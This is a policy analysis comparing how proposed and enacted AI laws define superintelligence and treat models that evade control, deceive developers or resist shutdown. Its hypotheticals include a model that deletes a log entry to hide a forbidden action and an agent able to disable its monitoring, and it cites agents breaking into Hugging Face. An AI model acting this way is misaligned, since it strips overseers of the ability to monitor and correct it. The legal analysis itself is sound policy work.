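In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a definition with much heavier consequences. Under their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, anyone who developed or deployed a system that met the definition could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The sponsors' wording changed during September. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described its contents more precisely. The sponsors introduced the bill and published its text on 23 September, with a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. *Sanders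 superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition in the published text.

| Version | Performance that is enough for a ban | Danger that is enough for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| One-page summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or is easy to modify so that it does | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
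| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds humans across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Bill text, as Stan describes it | Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The announcement comes closest to the circumvention condition, because an ability to subvert shutdown commands would have been enough for a ban. The one-page summary and the press release instead list that ability among the dangerous capabilities whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. A developer whose model could resist shutdown would then have to fix the model, but would not necessarily have built something illegal.

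In every version, a system meets the definition if it is either high-performing or dangerous. Under the bill, a machine that outperformed people in most domains would be illegal even if it were incapable of disobeying an order. Sanders combined the two properties when he called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", in a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Someone who read only that post might think the ban applied only to machines with both properties.

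A remark by Casar suggests why the sponsors might want a definition that doesn't require the ability to escape human control. He warned that superintelligence could kill countless people if "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". A definition that required this ability would exclude a fully obedient system, even one controlled by a dictator or a criminal.

The alternative condition, about the danger of a system disempowering humanity, is far harder to meet than the circumvention condition and is closer to Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI or Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. It is also nearly impossible to test. A prosecutor can prove that a defendant had weapons-grade uranium with a laboratory test, but the only direct proof that a system can disempower humanity is the kind of disaster the ban is meant to prevent.

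This matters more than the vagueness of S. 2938 because the penalties include prison terms, which the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and what they call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a researcher deciding whether to start a training run could reasonably object on those grounds.

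The performance wording narrowed between the summary and the press release, from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" and from "a broad range" of domains to "most". The earlier version might have covered products already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president said could qualify as AGI, as Axios noted. A model that equalled people in mathematics, coding, translation and a dozen other fields would arguably match them across a broad range, while still falling short in most domains on a longer list. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

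The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify one's own functions. These are easier to test than the disempowerment of humanity, and S. 2938's definition also requires self-modification. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. But the capacity to deceive humans is a broad criterion that even a poker program that bluffs would meet. A ban on every system able to deceive people would cover most chatbots.

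Stan reports that a separate part of the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and the same as the threshold for Gladstone's top licensing tier. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. This is the only test in the bill whose result a developer can work out before starting a training run.

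The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call it preferred a more measured approach.

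### Three invented systems

The differences between S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar bill are easier to see with examples. Imagine three systems.

- An obedient expert outperforms human professionals at most cognitive work and can run a project for a year. It stops whenever anyone tells it to, and it has no means of changing its own code or weights.
- A narrow hacking tool breaks into almost any network and copies itself onwards without help. It can do nothing else, and it took only 10^24 operations to train.
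- A general agent equals human professionals in most domains without beating them, and it can also run a project for a year. It can retrain itself, and could remove the part of itself that reports to its monitors.

| System | "Artificial superintelligence" under S. 2938? | Banned under the Sanders-Casar summary of 3 September? | Banned under their release of 23 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient expert | Not as built, but perhaps after an easy modification | Yes | Yes |
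| Narrow hacking tool | No | Perhaps, for "undermining" the US government | Probably not |
| General agent that can rewrite itself | Yes | Yes | Not for its performance, and only perhaps for its danger |

The hacking tool probably has the best chance of escaping human control tomorrow, but it meets neither the superintelligence nor the advanced-system definition in S. 2938. It does not match humans across most domains or tasks, which the first definition requires. It also took too little computation to meet the second, so its developer would not have to take part in the testing programme. If it spread across the internet against its maker's instructions, the bill would count that as a loss-of-control scenario, but it would not require anyone to test for that beforehand.

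The Sanders-Casar summary might cover a hacking tool that could wreck the tax authority's network, because it treats "undermining" the US government as a way to disempower humanity. Such an attack might well undermine the government, even though most of humanity would hardly notice it. The press release mentions only overthrowing the federal government, which is much harder to do by hacking alone.

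Whether the general agent is banned depends on whether a system must exceed human performance or only match it. Under the press release, the agent's performance alone would not make it illegal when its developer finished it. If it then retrained itself overnight and surpassed human professionals, the developer would own a banned system without having done anything more. The summary avoids this problem because a system only has to match humans to be covered. It also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the standard, which would include a system that can make the modification itself.

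### What the qualifying words do

Whether the obedient expert is superintelligent under S. 2938 depends almost entirely on the terms "can easily be modified" and "potentially". It clearly works autonomously and outperforms people, but it can't change itself. However, a machine that is expert at most cognitive work is probably also good at AI engineering, and in an afternoon an engineer could give it access to a copy of its own weights and some computers to experiment on.

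If granting access counts as modifying the system, the expert qualifies, and the circumvention requirement would exclude almost no other system that met the performance requirement. The bill's definition would then work much like one based on performance and autonomy. If only changes to the model count, the developer keeps the expert out of the category by withholding access. Neither reading is obviously right, because S. 2938 has no equivalent of the sentence in Executive Order 14110 about disregarding safeguards.

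The bill also needs a standard for "easily." Removing Llama 2's safeguards for $200 must count as easy, and repeating half of a $500 million training run must not. A modification that might cost $1 million is harder to classify because the bill does not specify whose effort counts. That amount is 0.2% of what the company spent on training, but a university might not be able to afford it. Models also become easier to modify as AI takes over engineering, so a model could enter the category several years after its release without being changed.

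The federal definition of a machine gun uses similar wording, and includes a weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. In 1973, an appeals court held that a gun met this definition even though restoring it would take a day's work in a properly equipped machine shop. Courts have decided such cases by looking at the time, tools and skill involved. They could do the same for AI, but developers would not know how courts would rule until after the first cases.

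Without such a phrase, a developer could sell a system with one ability switched off and let customers switch it on. The modified system must still exhibit all three characteristics together, so it isn't enough that one change would make it autonomous and another, incompatible change would let it rewrite itself.

The word "potentially" also widens the definition, by lowering the certainty that officials need. The third characteristic is that the AI can enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" circumvent control. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that the obedient expert could learn to rewrite itself and, if it did, a 10% chance that the changes would let it get around its controls, which makes the combined chance 2%. An official who needed to show that circumvention was more likely than not would leave the expert out.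 Under the bill's wording, 2% may be enough, because circumvention would still be a potential and arguably plausible outcome.

The clause in S. 2938 has a similar effect to "may" in the Gladstone glossary, except that it still excludes a system that testers are confident could never change itself. Testers will rarely be that confident about a very capable system. As with OpenAI's early announcement about Astra, failing to rule something out could be enough to put a system over the threshold.

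Including too many systems does little harm in S. 2938, because the label leads only to studies and recommendations. The same words would have much greater consequences in a criminal ban. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar uses "can easily be modified". Under that wording, a developer could have gone to prison for a model that was legal as built but that somebody else could easily have improved.

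### All AI as "Super Intelligence"

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "superintelligence" as a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence", not to describe machines that surpass humans. He said the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

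He made this official on 29 September 2026 with an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which the Hindustan Times printed in full. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies don't have to change statutes, existing contracts or earlier regulations.

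The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that an existing law gives artificial intelligence. Both terms mean a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Biden's order used the same legal definition for AI in general. The definition sets no performance threshold and doesn't mention escaping human control, so the order's use of Super Intelligence also covers spam filters.

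The government now uses the name "Super Intelligence" even for a spam filter. Only the capital letters and the space distinguish it from "superintelligence", the industry's name for a machine that surpasses the best human minds. If S. 2938 became law, the Energy Department might have to tell Congress that a "Super Intelligence" system was not an "artificial superintelligence". The order would not change the legal meaning of either bill, since a president cannot rewrite definitions that Congress enacts. The main risk is that readers will misunderstand, since someone who knows the term only from federal websites could easily think that Sanders wants to ban all AI.

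Agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the new name and "AI" on official pages. The State Department calls one programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. Six of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement have "AI" in their names.

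California rejected the change. On 30 September, a day after Trump's order, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-10-26, which directs state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government adopts. The order does not define how capable a system must be to count as AGI or superintelligence. In December, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from the following year Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier language model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it. That exception would restore a performance threshold, though Lieu did not propose one.

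Trump's order also calls for a new legal definition. His science and technology adviser had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to give him proposed legislative language. According to MeriTalk, the proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the legal definition of AI, identify any other laws that would need amending and recommend further executive action. It must also reflect the capabilities the order describes, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity, which a definition could do without mentioning outperforming people or escaping their control.

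No such definition appears to have become public by 6 December, eight days after the deadline. Giella, writing that day, gave only the definition borrowed from existing law and mentioned no proposed replacement. The adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order only requires him to submit the language to the president. Until Trump or Congress adopts another definition, Super Intelligence legally means the same as AI.

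## Laws that act on evasion of control without defining AGI

Lawmakers can regulate escape from human control without defining AGI. Several laws and bills identify the models they cover by training computation or the developer's revenue, both of which can be checked. They then attach duties to what those models do, including evading control. S. 2938 also uses a computing threshold, but it would have officials judge which systems might reach superintelligence, which the measures below do not require.

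*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on how to regulate the most advanced models. The consensus centres on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but the threshold spares small firms the heaviest paperwork.

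The law includes evasion of control in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

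A model that escaped its developer's control and then did nothing would not meet SB 53's definition unless large-scale harm was a foreseeable result. But a model can meet it without outperforming anyone. SB 53 therefore keeps something close to the circumvention condition, drops the performance condition and adds a requirement of serious harm.

The wording also limits the relevant controls to the developer's and the user's, whereas the Gladstone glossary left open whose controls matter. This omits most institutional controls, so a model that misled a government inspector on its developer's orders would not be evading control in this sense. The definition is harder to apply to a model that a criminal has tricked into ignoring its developer's rules. The model obeys its user completely but has arguably evaded its developer's control, and the word "or" suggests that evading either party's control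 is enough. The joined definition of AGI would exclude this case because a person found the way around the controls.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model circumventing oversight while the company uses it internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

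- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

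The rule on loss of control gives little early warning because it requires an injury. Suppose one escape in 200 injures somebody, and escapes are independent. The chance that none of the first 100 injures anyone is 0.995^100, or about 61%. The state would probably hear nothing about those escapes under this rule, even though they would be the best available evidence of what was coming.

The rule on deception partly fills the gap, because it applies even if nobody is hurt. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a company that tries to make its model lie in a test does not have to report each lie that results. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to stop running such tests. But the rule covers only lies to the developer, so a model that deceived an outside auditor would not trigger it unless the lie also helped to subvert the developer's own monitoring.

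### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed that June covered autonomy more broadly. Autonomous behavior that a model's user had not requested could count as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

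The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two laws with a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. All three have largely the same definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk, and cover deceptive evasion of a developer's controls or monitoring. They differ mainly in reporting deadlines and penalties. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the other two states allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

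Three of California's four categories require actual harm before an incident counts, but the deception category requires only increased risk. It is the only category under which California would learn of a model working against its developer before anyone was hurt. The comparison omits this exception when it describes the state laws as requiring actual harm.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same label to models trained with fewer operations.

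A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals among the possible causes. Developers are supposed to assess this risk before release and continue afterwards, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

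The code also separates a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. It lists the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, and power-seeking among the propensities. A developer therefore has to consider both, whereas only capabilities would matter under the joined definition of AGI.

Its rules on reporting incidents are narrower than its rules on assessing risks. A serious incident usually involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious cybersecurity breaches also count, and under the code these include a model copying its own weights out of the company. The developer must report such a breach within five days. If a model lied to its monitors but did not copy its weights out, that would normally affect the risk assessment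 but not require an incident report.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Most of its rules on frontier models came from the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft broadened the incident rules by removing the requirement for actual harm, so that the government would hear about a loss of control that hurt nobody, but narrowed them by leaving out deception.

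The draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover a model that escapes and causes damage gradually. If such a model stole $1 million from each of 1,200 companies over a year, the $1.2 billion total could pass the draft's threshold. Under California's law, a lawyer could argue that each theft was a separate incident and fell far below the threshold.

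In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He objected to a clause that would have imposed a three-year block on state laws regulating the development of AI models. Because the draft didn't cover deception, it could have displaced California's rule on deception without a federal replacement.

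*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed as a single bill. The drafters split it up, and 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### The FRONTIER Act

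Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill restores California's rule on deception almost word for word, along with the requirement that catastrophic harm come from a single incident. It also keeps the draft's approach to harm, so "Loss of control of such model" is reportable even if nothing else happens.

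The bill does not define loss of control. A broad reading would require developers to report any model that leaves a test environment, even for a minute, and could produce thousands of reports about trivial faults. A narrow reading would require a report only after the developer has tried and failed to stop the model, and could leave out most of the warnings that officials would want.

The Hugging Face break-in would not be a reportable loss of control in California, because nobody was hurt. It could be reportable there as deception, but only if agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would probably be reportable even without an injury, because the agents had escaped.

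Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers of developer.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework and a yearly audit |
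| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The outside organisation would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, if a model promised $30 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass. If the chance were 4%, the expected loss would be $40 billion and the model would fail. The benefits and the risk would both be guesses, and a small change in the estimated chance of disaster could reverse the result.

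The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A company that violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

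The bill therefore sets a much lower threshold for reporting an escape than for suspending a model. Even after ten reports of loss of control from one company, an official could not suspend its model without evidence that an incident on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was present or impending.

Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods each year halved the computation needed for a given level of ability, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 1.5 × 10^26 next year and 7.5 × 10^25 the year after. It would then fall outside the law, although it would be just as able to get past its controls.

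By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would widen incident reporting, add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps to build its successors, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

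Trahan published a summary of the revision on 19 November and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record still has the wording introduced in July and lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The scope of the wider reporting rule depends on wording that could easily change again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

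Also on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down or slow their AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the events that could lead to such an order include an AI's efforts to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, loss-of-control scenarios, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Under Lieu's bill, the government could consider shutting down a model for hiding its capabilities or trying to evade a shutdown order, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill's thresholds for deaths and damage are far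 lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, although the power is much the same.

The duty to keep a working off switch is probably the more important half of the bill, because a shutdown order is useless once a company can no longer stop its model. The duty applies before anything has gone wrong, though it would not prevent a copy from running on a server the company doesn't own.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that take more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If "it" means the individual model, every new model would be exempt until it had been on sale for a year. GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months, so a model could be out of date before the law applied to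 it. Politico describes the test as revenue from "such technology", which would avoid the problem if that phrase covers all of a company's models together.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This exclusion is much broader than California's exception for tests designed to elicit deception. Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to pass the bill, but the bill might not have covered it, because the break-in began in a cybersecurity evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

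### What triggers each duty

| Measure | Trigger | Is harm required? | Does deception count? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | For loss of control, yes. For deception, no | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Broadly as in California | Yes | Signed. Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
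| EU code of practice | Systemic risk, then any serious incident | To assess a risk, no. To report an incident, usually | As a cause of risk, but not normally as an incident by itself | In use, voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | A critical safety incident | No | No | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A critical safety incident, or imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order | For loss of control or deception, no | Yes, on the same terms as in California | In committee, with a revision under way |
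| AI Kill Switch Act | Concealment, evasion of shutdown, loss of control, or large-scale harm | Not for the first three | Yes, if the model conceals its capabilities | In committee |

The federal bills will expire if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership as caucus chair in January, wants his bill passed before the deadline.

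Two stronger proposals appeared at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials require a specified level of human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

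### A lie that hurts nobody

Suppose a large company's model manages stock for a chain of supermarkets, and the company requires it to log every outside service it contacts. The model uses a forbidden service to finish a job sooner, then deletes the entry from the log. An engineer notices the gap a week later. The shelves are full and nobody has been hurt.

Under California's law, this counts as a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, and it happened outside any test. The company has to report it only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose the company had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from this model at 1 in 100,000 and now puts it at 1 in 10,000. The risk has risen tenfold, but by only 0.009 percentage points. A cautious lawyer would report the lie because of the tenfold rise, but a less cautious one could decide that the increase in percentage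 points is too small to require a report. New York's law would raise much the same question and give the company less time to answer it.

A signatory to the EU code would have to consider the lie when assessing loss of control, but probably would not have to file an incident report. Under the Great American AI Act, the company would have to report the lie only if it amounted to loss of control.

The FRONTIER Act could apply in two ways. As in California, the company would have to report the lie if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If it didn't, officials could still argue that the company had lost control of the model for an afternoon. The company would reply that it could have switched the model off at any time if it had known there was a reason to.

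Lieu's bill is the hardest to apply because its trigger, as Politico describes it, concerns hidden capabilities, and the model hid an action. Deleting the entry would also have hidden a capability if the company had believed the model couldn't reach outside services. If the company already knew the model could reach them, the deception might not trigger the bill.

Now suppose the model deletes the entry during a test of its hacking skills. California's exception does not clearly apply, because nobody designed the test to elicit deception. Lieu's exception does apply, because the test is structured. The same behaviour is equally good evidence about the model whether or not a test was running.

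All of these rules depend on somebody noticing the deception, as do the incident logs that METR wants companies to keep, so successful deception goes unreported.

### Does policy need a definition of AGI?

The measures in the table cover escape, deception and shutdown without defining AGI. This supports the case for focusing policy on specific capabilities, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made in *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025). A Federation of American Scientists roundtable in January 2026 also favoured this approach.

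Specific capabilities are easier to test for than AGI. OpenAI could conclude that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity before anyone agreed on whether Astra was AGI. A government that waited for that agreement would have acted late. A single capability can also make a system dangerous even if the system is poor at everything else, as with a computer worm. If Milton Mueller is right that physical and economic limits keep intelligence from leading to domination, that is another reason to watch what systems can do in practice.

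A rule about a capability needs a way to measure it, and there is no agreed measure of loss of control. Replacing "AGI" with "able to evade human control" avoids the dispute over which humans a system must outperform, but people would still have to agree on which controls it must evade.

The case for a definition is strongest where a government has to act before any incident. Incident rules depend on someone surviving the incident and being able to respond. They work for a model that deletes a log entry, but would fail for a system whose first successful escape was permanent, because nobody could act on the report. A ban such as the one in the Sanders-Casar bill aims to stop people from building such a system at all, so it has to define which systems are prohibited.

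A treaty has the same need, because each country has to know what it is giving up and what to look for in the others. Nuclear treaties offer a partial guide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 never defines a nuclear weapon, which has caused little trouble because governments broadly agree on what one is. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America defines them by what a device can do and whether its characteristics suit it to war. Inspectors count nuclear material rather than applying either test directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb.

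An AI treaty could similarly describe the danger in its text and give inspectors a threshold of training computation. This threshold would be less stable than the one for plutonium, because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends largely on physics, while the computation needed for a given level of ability falls as methods improve. Negotiators would have to keep revising the threshold, and they would need the description of the danger to know what the threshold was for.

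The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers also fit this pattern. The secretary of commerce could use them before anyone had been hurt, and the bill does not mention AGI. It defines a class of models by computation and then requires a finding of danger. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, whether or not an incident had occurred. So the argument for naming a class in advance is sound, but the class doesn't have to be AGI. The invented systems from the last section show the drawbacks of relying on computation. The narrow hacking tool falls below every computing threshold in these measures. The obedient expert would probably be above them, so its developer would have to publish reports about a system that had never disobeyed anyone.

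A definition based on performance would cover an AI that has expert abilities and obeys its owner. There is a reason to cover such an AI, because its owner would have great power over everyone else. Rules about evasion do not address that danger. A government that worries about who controls very capable AI, as well as whether anyone does, has to define "very capable".

A 2026 paper raises a different concern, that vague definitions shift power to those who choose them. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was a commercial example of this problem. Under a criminal ban, that power would go to prosecutors and judges, or to an agency that could tighten the definition against one company and relax it for another. A developer with good lobbyists might prefer a vague law to a strict one, expecting to influence how officials interpret it.

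Laws that leave out AGI still have this problem. Whoever decides what "loss of control" means under the FRONTIER Act will determine whether the government receives a handful of reports a year or thousands. In California, a company whose model lies to it makes the first decision about whether the lie shows "materially increased catastrophic risk."
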